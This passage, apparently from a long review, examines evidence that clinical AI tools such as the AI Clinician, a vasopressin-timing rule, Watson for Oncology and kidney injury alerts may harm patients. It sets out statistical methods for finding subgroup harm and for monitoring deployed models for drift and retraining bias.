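Confounding also affects simpler comparisons. The 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the AI Clinician recommended. But very ill patients tend to get very large doses. If a policy recommends moderate doses for most people, the patients whose doses differ most from its recommendations will often be the sickest, and more of them will die even if the large doses helped them.

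Jeter and colleagues critiqued the AI Clinician directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019). They built their own version of the system from the records of 5,366 patients and compared its estimated results with those of doctors and of a policy that gave nobody any fluids or vasopressors. In most runs, the policy of giving neither scored better than the doctors' treatment, so the method is not a safe guide to care for patients in septic shock.

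Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation discards every patient who received either treatment, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain their policy's score, because their policy recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This shows that the two policies differ, but not that the estimate for theirs is sound. In the invented example, the policy recommends high doses for the severely ill, but the estimate may still be based only on mildly ill patients.

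The developers said they had restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. Even at 5%, only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended treatment at two such decisions in a row.

The developers also reported that their model of how patients move between states predicted 22.47% mortality under doctors' usual care, close to the actual 22.5%. Like any validation on past records, this does not test what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

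Jeter and colleagues also questioned how the system would treat individuals by plotting the doses their version suggested for one patient with low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single patient proves little, that the model was not their own, and that the case was unusual because the patient's doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse; a patient in shock can get much worse in less time.

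The AI Clinician's developers replied, most importantly, that it was research and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. They had evaluated it only on past records and called for prospective tests before any clinical use. The harm that the critics described is therefore possible but has not been measured.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* later examined how clinicians respond to such advice. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real past cases with the help of a system based on the AI Clinician. They often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. This could create a new risk, because a patient could get a combination of treatments that neither the policy nor the doctor alone would have chosen. For example, the policy might recommend less fluid and more vasopressors, and the doctor might cut the fluid but wait to start the vasopressors.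 The study could not measure any effect on patients because they had already been treated.

### Learned timing of vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that decides every hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

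The rule would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It would also have recommended starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower. When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. The table gives this result and the results when the researchers varied the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds of death when care matched the rule, relative to when it did not (95% interval) |
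|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Adjusted for differences between hospitals and units (Pittsburgh hospitals only) | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Less weight on later outcomes in training | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weight for every part of the reward | Not significant |

The reward included blood pressure and the norepinephrine dose as well as survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so a rule that starts it early is rewarded to some extent whether or not more patients live. Komorowski and colleagues had rewarded only survival because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes led to more deaths.

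Confounding is again the main difficulty. The records did not capture the source of a patient's infection or how soon doctors controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both following the rule and survival, each by a factor of about 1.46. Prompt drainage of an abscess, for example, could plausibly have links that strong.

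They also tested the method on whether patients died in an odd or an even hour, which the rule could not affect. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. Chance could explain this, but the interval is too wide to rule out a false association as strong as the claimed benefit.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reports that previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, though those trials did not test this rule. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

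If the rule is wrong, the patients most at risk are those with milder shock, whom doctors now treat without vasopressin. The drug narrows blood vessels and can cut off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences by age, sex or race, but those comparisons have the same weaknesses as the main result. The researchers say randomised trials are needed before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to use the model in clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

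### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped train it, partly on invented cases. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for the health news site STAT that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. The cancer centre said the recommendation was part of a test and did not involve a real patient.

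Hospitals in several countries were using the system by then. Published studies of it mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors, which cannot show whether patients did better or worse. The reports document bad advice, but nobody measured its effect on patients.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Of these four cases, COAG provides by far the strongest evidence of harm, because it compared similar Black patients with and without the genetic formula. Watson for Oncology ranks second. Its bad advice is documented and hospitals were using it, but harm to patients is only a possibility. The AI Clinician ranks third, because the criticism concerns an estimate of benefit and its developers did not offer it for clinical use. The vasopressin rule ranks last, because the available data suggest a benefit, though an uncertain one.

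The harm measured in COAG was about two days of poorly controlled clotting, which is much less serious than the deaths that alerts may have caused in the kidney injury trial.

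## Estimating which patients benefit and which are harmed

The warfarin trial measured a loss for Black patients because its investigators knew in advance to examine that group. Most investigators don't know which group to examine, so they usually divide the patients in several ways, such as by age, sex and diabetes, and check each time whether the treatment works differently in the two groups. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction.

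### Testing one subgroup at a time

Each subgroup test has a 5% chance of finding an interaction where none exists, so running more tests makes a false positive more likely. *Lower or higher oxygenation targets in the intensive care unit* examined 14 subgroups in data from two trials. If 14 tests are independent and the treatment works equally well for everyone, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

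Subgroup tests also miss real differences. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them treated, and the outcome has variance σ². The treatment effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 patients each, so its variance is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N. In a subgroup with half the patients, the variance of the effect doubles to 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between the effects in two such subgroups, so its variance is 16σ²/N. A trial therefore needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size.

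For example, a treatment might lower mortality by 6 percentage points in men and 2 in women. The average effect is then 4 points, and so is the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 29% chance of detecting the interaction. If the investigators ran 14 tests and divided the usual P value threshold by 14 to limit false positives, that chance would fall to about 7%. To detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect, the trial would need four times as many patients if the groups were equal in size, and 11 times as many if one group had only a tenth of the patients.

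Large effects in opposite directions are easier to detect. In the invented hospital, where a tool cut the risk of death from 10% to 8% for most patients but doubled it for a tenth of them, the effects in the two groups differ by 12 percentage points (the interaction), while the average benefit is only 0.8 points. A trial with 5,000 of these patients would have about a 16% chance of detecting the average benefit and about a 95% chance of detecting the interaction, if someone thought to test that group.

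Even a correct subgroup result can be hard to use. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* that every patient belongs to many subgroups at once. If a treatment seems to help older people and harm people with diabetes, a doctor still doesn't know whether to give it to an older patient with diabetes.

### Sorting patients by risk

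In 2020 an expert panel published the PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity), which recommends combining many patient characteristics into a single prediction. It describes two ways to do this, risk modelling and effect modelling.

In risk modelling, analysts use a model to predict each patient's chance of the trial's main outcome. They then divide the patients into groups by predicted risk, often quarters, and compare treated and untreated patients within each group. This requires only one main comparison. There is also good reason to expect the benefit to differ between groups, because a treatment that reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion lowers it by more percentage points in patients at higher risk.

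As in Kent and colleagues' example, a fixed risk of harm can still make such a treatment harmful on balance for patients at low risk. Dividing patients into quarters by risk of stroke shows where the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of strokes and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients, whatever their risk of stroke. Each row below gives figures per 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Risk of stroke without the drug | Strokes prevented | Serious bleeds caused | Net change in bad outcomes |
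|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 2% | 4 | 10 | 6 more |
| Second quarter | 5% | 10 | 10 | None |
| Third quarter | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer |
| Highest quarter | 23% | 46 | 10 | 36 fewer |
| Everyone | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer |

If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, a patient gains from the drug only when

risk of stroke × 0.2 > 0.01,

which means a risk above 5%.

Selby and colleagues describe a real trial with a similar pattern. Apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, roughly halved the rate of clots among outpatients with cancer. But the two thirds of patients with a predicted risk below 8% had more bleeding with the drug and no benefit. In two trials of surgery for prostate cancer, the relative benefit was about the same at every level of risk. For today's patients in the lowest quarter of risk, though, surgery would reduce deaths from the cancer over 15 years by only about 0.2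 percentage points.

High-risk patients do not always gain the most. A programme in which nurses followed up sepsis patients helped only those in the middle two quarters of risk. Full-dose heparin for COVID-19 had no average benefit in trials, but the 60% of patients at lowest risk did better with it and the 30% at highest risk seemed to do worse. Selby and colleagues suggest that some patients at very high risk have damage that treatment cannot reverse.

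Analysts can use an existing risk model or build one from the trial's own data. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* builds one from a stroke trial's data, but notes that under the PATH statement, a good model developed outside the trial is preferable if one exists.

Risk modelling finds harm only if the harm varies with risk. It would have missed the harm in the invented hospital, where all 1,000 patients had the same 10% risk. The PATH panel also expected it to find little in trials with no average effect, which include most trials of kidney injury alerts.

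### Predicting the effect itself

In effect modelling, analysts try to estimate the conditional average treatment effect directly from a patient's characteristics. A model that does this is called an uplift model, a term from marketing, where companies want to know which customers will buy something only because of an advertisement.

One of the simplest methods is the T-learner. Suppose half the patients in a trial had alerts. An analyst trains one model to predict death in patients with alerts and another to predict it in patients without, then enters a new patient's details into both. If the first model predicts a 14% risk and the second 11%, an alert would raise that patient's risk of death by an estimated 3 percentage points.

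The weakness is that the estimated effect combines the errors of both models. If each prediction has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8, and its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points. Both models can predict deaths well while the difference between their predictions is mostly noise, because a patient's risk of death depends far more on age and illness than on an alert.

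An S-learner instead uses a single model with the treatment as one of its inputs. An X-learner uses each of the T-learner's models to estimate how patients in the opposite group would have fared, then trains new models on the differences between those estimates and the actual outcomes. A DR-learner also uses each patient's chance of being treated, which protects against some errors when that chance varied between patients. Statisticians call these methods meta-learners because they can be built from almost any prediction method.

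A causal forest searches for differences in effect from the start. It consists of many decision trees. Each tree is grown from a random sample of the trial's patients, in the following steps.

1. The program divides the sample at random into two halves.
2. Using only the first half, it tries many ways to split the patients, such as over and under 70, and keeps the split with the largest difference in treatment effect between the two sides. It then splits each side again in the same way, and stops before the groups get too small.
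3. It sorts the patients in the second half into the groups it has just defined. In each group, the estimated effect is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients from this second half.

Statisticians call this use of separate halves honest splitting. Suppose an alert has no effect on anyone and the program tries 20 unrelated splits. The largest of the 20 differences in estimated effect will typically be about two standard errors from zero, because it was selected for being the largest. Estimating the effect from the same patients used to choose the split would make this chance difference look real. In the second half, the same split will show a difference of about zero on average. However, each tree then uses only half its patients to estimate effects.

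To make a prediction for a new patient, the program counts how often each trial patient falls into the same final group as the new patient. It gives more weight to trial patients who share a group with the new patient more often, and its estimate is the weighted difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients. The program can also calculate a confidence interval from how much the estimates vary between sets of trees grown from different parts of the data.

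These intervals need large samples to be reliable, and they describe the average effect among similar patients, not the effect on one person. They also do not account for the number of patients checked. If a treatment affects nobody and an analyst calculates 95% intervals for 1,000 patients, about 25 of the intervals will suggest harm by chance.

### A test of oxygen targets

*Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (Buell, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) applied an effect model to the long-running question of whether doctors should aim for a higher or lower level of oxygen in the blood of patients on ventilators. Several trials had found no average difference in outcomes between the two.

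The researchers trained their model on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American medical centre. They compared six methods on these data and chose the best, an R-learner. This method predicts the treatment and the outcome from a patient's characteristics and subtracts those predictions from the actual values. It then models how what remains of the outcome varies with what remains of the treatment. The researchers tested the model on ICU-ROX, a trial of 965 patients in Australia and New Zealand. The predicted effect of the lower target ranged from a 27 percentage point decrease in mortality to a 34 percentage point increase.

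The researchers then divided the ICU-ROX patients into thirds by predicted effect and compared deaths within 28 days.

| Patients the model expected to do better with | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower target (322) | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Either target (322) | 28.7% | 28.5% | +0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| The higher target (321) | 32.9% | 19.9% | +13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

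Differences this large between the thirds would be unlikely by chance alone (P = 0.02). The clearest result is in the bottom row, where mortality was 13 percentage points higher with the lower target. Because ICU-ROX assigned the targets at random, this difference measures harm to the group as a whole, and nobody could have identified that group from a single characteristic. The benefit in the top row could be due to chance.

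### Ways to check the predictions

A single patient's actual treatment effect can't be observed, so every check of predicted effects relies on groups or pairs of patients. One such check, calibration for benefit, compares the average predicted effect in each group with the observed difference between its treated and untreated patients. Buell and colleagues found good agreement in their three groups, but the intervals around the observed differences are about 20 points wide, so predictions that were wrong by several points could also have passed.

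Another measure, the C-for-benefit, works like an AUC for treatment effects. An analyst matches each treated patient with an untreated patient for whom the model predicts a similar benefit. A pair counts as a benefit if only the untreated patient died, as a harm if only the treated patient died, and as no difference otherwise. The C-for-benefit is the chance that, when two pairs have different results, the pair with the better result had the higher predicted benefit. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The oxygen model scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60.

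That is low compared with a typical AUC, but even a perfect model would score well below 1. Suppose an alert lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10% in half the patients and raises it from 10% to 20% in the other half. A model that knew all these risks exactly would have a C-for-benefit of only about 0.60, because which patients die would still depend on chance.

The Qini curve shows the estimated number of lives a hospital would save by treating only the patients with the highest predicted benefit. To draw it, an analyst ranks patients by predicted benefit, then estimates the lives saved by treating the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The results for each third of patients in the oxygen study give a rough version of this curve.

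| Who gets the lower target | Lives saved per 100 patients, by the model's ranking | Lives saved if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Two thirds | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Everyone | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The second column rises and then falls because the lower target harms the last third of patients to receive it. The Qini value is the area between the model's curve and the line for choosing patients at random, so a useless ranking would score about zero.

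A rank-weighted average treatment effect generalises this idea. For the top fraction q of the ranking, let

T(q) = average benefit in the top fraction q − average benefit in everyone.

For the top third in the oxygen study, T is 6.1 − (−2.4) = 8.5 points. The rank-weighted effect is a weighted average of T(q) over all values of q,

∫₀¹ w(q) T(q) dq.

Setting w(q) = q gives the area between the two Qini lines. Setting w(q) = 1 puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking, which is useful when looking for a small group with a large effect. To look for harm, an analyst can rank patients by predicted harm instead. If the interval for the result excludes zero, the model ranks patients better than chance. But a model could pass this test by separating patients who benefit a lot from patients who benefit a little, so evidence of harm has to come from the effect in the worst-ranked group.

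### What the oxygen model might be worth

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower if every patient had received the target the model predicted would be better for them, instead of one assigned at random. The death rates in the three groups imply a smaller gain. Mortality in ICU-ROX was 30.2%, and it would have been about 27%, or 3 points lower, if the first third of patients had received the lower target, the last third the higher target and the middle third either one. The 6.4-point figure matches the difference between giving everyone the target predicted to be better and giving everyone the other one, but random assignment had already given half the patients the former.

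A hospital that now uses the higher target for all its patients would gain only about 2 points, all from the first third, whose result might be due to chance.

Even 2 points would save a great many lives across all intensive care units. In an editorial quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*, the critical care specialist Derek Angus called the consequences "staggering" if the results are true and apply elsewhere. Both conditions are open to doubt. The model did worse when Buell and colleagues trained it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT, which they attribute to ICU-ROX's smaller size.

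The model also favoured the higher target more often for patients with sepsis, but *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a meta-analysis, suggests that lower targets may help these patients. The two findings don't directly conflict, because sepsis was present in only 13% of the third of patients for whom the model favoured the higher target.

Larger trials could test the model better. *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* discusses a trial that was big enough to detect a 2.5-point change in outcomes and found no average benefit from restricting oxygen. That result neither supports nor refutes the model, which predicts benefits and harms that largely cancel out. Running the model on the trial's individual patients would be informative, as would MEGA-ROX, a trial of about 40,000 patients with planned comparisons for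 sepsis and brain injury.

### How often effect models hold up

The oxygen model is unusual because it passed a test in a second trial. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, applied 17 methods to data from two very large trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. They trained each method on two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, and also trained on one trial and tested on the other.

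All the methods found some patients whom aspirin appeared to help and others whom it appeared to harm. The pattern looked convincing among the patients used for training, where those with predicted harm did worse on aspirin than without it, but it disappeared among new patients from the same trial. The table gives the C-for-benefit for five of the methods in the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency at six months.

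| Method | Patients used for training | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| T-learner with random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| X-learner with Bayesian regression trees | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The T-learner with random forests fitted its training data almost exactly. Honest splitting reduced this problem in the causal forest but did not make its ranking useful. Of the 16 methods for which one measure of calibration was available, 14 did worse on it with new patients than a model that assumed the same effect for everyone.

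Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are not ready to guide the treatment of individuals. Their results may be stronger evidence that the methods find false differences than that they miss real ones. If aspirin has much the same effect on all stroke patients, or if its effect depends on something the trials did not record, no method could have succeeded. In a simulation of 20,000 patients with known differences in effect, logistic regression recovered the differences if its assumptions matched the simulation, but causal forests and the T-learner with random forests still did poorly.

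The aspirin study also shows why a hospital should not accept an effect model just because it predicts outcomes well. Even the simple T-learner with logistic regression predicted death and dependency accurately in both trials, but its predictions of who would benefit were worthless.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and modelled differences in treatment effect. Together, the reports used data from 162 trials.

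| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects differed between patients | 23 | 31 |
| Claims the reviewers found credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

These percentages reflect the reviewers' judgments of credibility, not replication rates. They scored it partly by how many characteristics a team had tested and whether earlier evidence supported them, so the criteria themselves favoured risk models. One of the reviewers, David Kent, was also the lead author of the PATH statement, which recommends risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect.

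The reviewers gave a lot of weight to external validation, and nine of the ten credible effect models had passed it. Only ten of the 41 effect models had been tested on outside data, and teams may be less likely to publish a model that fails.

Some analyses of the same data contradict each other. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that effects differed between patients. Two others analysed a trial of dabigatran against warfarin. One reported that three patient characteristics changed the effect, while the other tried four machine-learning methods and found no differences in effect. Trials with no average effect seem especially likely to produce doubtful claims. Twelve reports used effect modelling in such trials, and 11 claimed to find differences, but the reviewers found only three of these claims credible, including the one from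 the oxygen study.

Still, 24 of the 65 reports found differences that were credible and large enough to affect treatment. In 19 of these, the treatment helped on average, but the models identified 5% to 67% of patients as having no expected benefit or possibly net harm. The average benefit was strong in 14 of the 19. A good average result is therefore weak evidence that a treatment suits everyone in the trial.

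All of these models used data from randomised trials, at least for testing, but researchers also build uplift models from ordinary patient records. *Uplift modeling to determine which fluid-norepinephrine regime* (Huber, Furrer and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1,482 bladder operations at one hospital to look for the combination of fluid and norepinephrine that would prevent kidney injury in each patient. Such a model faces the same confounding as the AI Clinician, because anaesthetists chose the treatments for reasons that may also have affected the patients' kidneys.

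### Predicting who benefits from a kidney alert

Researchers tested kidney injury alerts in a trial that found no average effect, then built an uplift model, and then tested the model's advice in another trial. Wilson and colleagues published the first trial in 2015. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that it took place at the University of Pennsylvania and assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care.

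In 2018, researchers reanalysed data from 2,278 of these patients to see whether the alert had helped some and harmed others. They trained three uplift models and one ordinary risk model on 70% of the patients, then tested them on the other 30% (about 680 people). The outcome was the largest relative change in creatinine over three days. A rise means the kidneys are getting worse.

Alerts were associated with a 5.3% lower change in creatinine in patients with high uplift scores (P = 0.03) and a 5.3% higher change in those with low scores (P = 0.005). All three uplift models separated patients this way, but the risk model did not. A hospital that sent alerts only for its highest-risk patients would therefore have had no reason to expect better results than from sending them for everyone. Older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine tended to have high uplift scores, which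 the researchers took as a sign that alerts help when kidney injury develops slowly.

The measured difference was small, and it was in a blood test, not in deaths or dialysis. For a patient with a creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, 5.3% is about 0.08 milligrams per decilitre, while the usual definition of kidney injury requires a rise of at least 0.3. The agreement between the three models is also weaker support than it seems, because the researchers tested all of them on the same 680 patients from one hospital.

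It is also unclear how the alerts could have had these effects. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* notes that the alerts did not change how doctors managed kidney injury overall. Doctors may have done more for some patients and less for others, but the average doesn't show whether they did.

### The trial of the model's advice

Yale researchers tested an uplift model prospectively in ELAIA-3. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, they scored each patient's probability of benefiting from an alert, then randomly assigned patients to two groups. Clinicians got alerts only for patients with scores above 0.5 in the "recommended" group, and only for those with scores below 0.5 in the "anti-recommended" group. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

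Comparing the model's advice with its opposite makes the effect of following the advice easier to detect. Suppose half the patients have high scores, and alerts lower the rate of the main outcome by 2 points in that half and raise it by 2 points in the other. Compared with no alerts, following the advice lowers the overall rate by 1 point and reversing it raises the rate by 1 point. The difference between the two groups in ELAIA-3 would therefore be 2 points. In a trial that compared the advice with alerts for everyone, or for no one, the difference would be only 1 point, and detecting it would take four times as many patients.

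This design can make useless scores look useful if the two halves are unequal. Suppose 70% of patients have high scores and alerts lower everyone's rate by 2 points, whatever their score. The recommended group would still do better by 0.8 points, because more of its patients had alerts. The researchers can check for this by comparing patients with and without alerts separately among high scorers and low scorers, since alerts were assigned at random within each set. This would also show whether alerts harm the low-scoring patients, which the overall comparison cannot.

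The trial enrolled 2,046 patients at four teaching hospitals, half the planned 4,092 listed on Power, a website where people can find trials to join. This makes the confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they would have been with the planned number.

Yale first submitted the registry entry in 2016. According to Syfrah's copy of it, enrolment began in February 2024 and Yale posted the results in October 2025. The entry lists three limitations. The researchers randomised individual patients, which could make any effect look smaller, for example because a clinician who sees alerts for some patients may watch the rest more closely. The trial took place in one health system, and the alert mostly gave information, without advice for the particular patient.

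### Harm that depends on the hospital

An uplift model built only on patients' characteristics can miss the kind of harm that ELAIA-1 suggested, because those characteristics did not explain it. With alerts, the death rate was 7 percentage points higher at the two non-teaching hospitals and about 1 point lower at the four teaching hospitals. If two patients have the same age, sex and test results but are in different types of hospital, a model that does not include the hospital must predict the same effect for both. About 13% of the trial's patients were at non-teaching hospitals, so the predicted effect on the death rate would be roughly zero (0.13 × 7 − 0.87 × 1).

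Adding more patients from the same six hospitals would not correct this. The usual checks would not reveal it either, because they group patients by predicted effect. All patients with a predicted effect of zero would be in one group, and their average effect would be about zero.

Analysts could add the hospital to the model, but then it could make predictions only for hospitals that took part in the trial. To predict the effect at a new hospital, the model would have to learn which features of a hospital matter, such as its staffing or whether it trains doctors. ELAIA-1 had 6,030 patients but only six hospitals, so it provides only six observations for learning this. The oxygen model had even fewer, since all its training patients came from one medical centre. The International Stroke Trial, by contrast, enrolled patients at 467 hospitals.

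ELAIA-3 included only teaching hospitals. Even if its uplift scores for kidney alerts worked well there, staff at a hospital like the two where more patients died would not know whether following the scores was safe.

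## Monitoring a tool after it is in use

A hospital that differs from those in a tool's trials can find out whether the tool is safe there only by monitoring its effects once staff start using it. The hospital can track four things, each of which can reveal some kinds of harm but miss others.

| What the hospital tracks | Harm it can help reveal | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and number of alerts | A broken data feed, or a flood of alerts that distracts staff | Wrong predictions that arrive at the usual rate |
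| Accuracy | Missed cases and false alarms | Harm from the response to a correct alert |
| Clinicians' actions | Ignored alerts, delays, and drugs for patients who don't need them | Treatment that looks appropriate but makes patients worse |
| Patients' outcomes | Extra deaths and complications | Harm to a small group, or any harm if there is nothing to compare the outcomes with |

In ELAIA-1, the trial of kidney injury alerts, the first three would have raised little concern. The possible harm appeared only when researchers compared deaths with and without alerts at each type of hospital, a comparison the trial's safety board had not made.

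Outcomes are hard to interpret without such a comparison. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that if outcomes don't improve after a tool arrives, the model may be poor, clinicians may not trust it, or there may be no effective treatment. If outcomes do improve, the reason may be the season or a change in care other than the tool.

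Hospitals can also examine single cases. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews like the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Staff would reconstruct what the tool showed, who saw it and which version was running. A review could catch a dangerous drug recommendation but would probably miss a small rise in deaths among very ill patients, because no single death would look unusual.

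### Drift

A model that worked well when a hospital installed it may stop working well as patients, treatments and record-keeping change, a problem statisticians call drift. COVID-19 caused a sudden change of this kind in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many patients triggered an Epic Sepsis Model alert each day, before and after their health system's first COVID-19 case.

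| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the share to only 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day came from changes in who was in hospital or how ill they were.

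The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A count of alerts is useful here because staff can check it without waiting to learn who had sepsis. But the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the count does not show how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts could have led to the wrong care, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and antibiotics do not treat a virus. The alerts could therefore have harmed patients, but nobody measured whether they did.

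### How treatment distorts accuracy

Accuracy is harder to track than the number of alerts because a tool can change the outcomes it predicts. As in the radiotherapy example, this can make a harmful tool look accurate and a helpful one appear to be failing.

Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without the tool, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Because of the alerts, clinicians treat 100 more patients, and the treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points on average, which prevents 20 cases.

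| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of all cases that the tool flagged | 75% | 67% |

The model hasn't changed, but a smaller share of its alerts now appear correct and it seems to miss a larger share of cases. Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the tool has changed the overall rate of the outcome. If the treatment works as well as it did before, this change equals the change in the share of patients treated times the effect of the treatment, or 0.10 × −0.20 = −0.02. They divide this by the share of patients flagged and subtract the result from the observed share of alerts that are correct, which gives 0.20 − (−0.02/0.20) = 0.30, or 30%. A similar formula brings the share of cases caught back to 75%. In their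 simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value when the tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the model has become less accurate, so only 20% of flagged patients deteriorate. A hospital that wrongly assumed a 20-point benefit would adjust the figure back to 30% and conclude that the model was fine. Estimating the effect from patient records also reintroduces confounding.

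Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid estimating the effect of treatment by following only untreated patients and comparing those with similar scores. Suppose 25% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat the ones who look worst, perhaps only 18% of the untreated patients deteriorate. The monitor looks for a change from 18%, so it works as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. If they start choosing differently, it may raise a false alarm or miss a real decline in the tool's performance.

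The method also needs some high-scoring patients to go untreated. In the simulations, clinicians who trusted the model too much could delay detection by treating nearly everyone it flagged. The researchers tested the method on real records from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the pandemic when the model was left unchanged, but a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

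### When retraining makes predictions worse

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends checking the calibration of its intensive-care model every three months and refitting the predictions to recent outcomes if calibration has drifted too far. This is reasonable if nobody changes treatment because of the scores, but if clinicians do, the recent outcomes include the effect of the old model.

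Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show what can happen when a hospital repeatedly retrains a model on outcomes that the model has influenced. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a bad outcome, treatment halves it, and clinicians treat anyone with a score above 30%. The first model correctly scores these patients at 40%, so clinicians treat them and only 20% have the outcome. A model trained on those results scores similar patients at 20%, so clinicians stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. The next model scores them at 40% again. Clinicians therefore leave these patients untreated under every second model, although each model fits its training data perfectly.

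If clinicians respond more gradually, the scores can settle. Suppose the risk is 50% without treatment, and each percentage point in the score leads to enough treatment to lower the risk by 0.4 points. Successive models would predict 50%, 30%, 38% and 35%, eventually settling near 36%. The final model is accurate for patients who get the treatment it prompts. But it understates their risk without treatment, so clinicians who see 36% will treat less than if they saw 50%.

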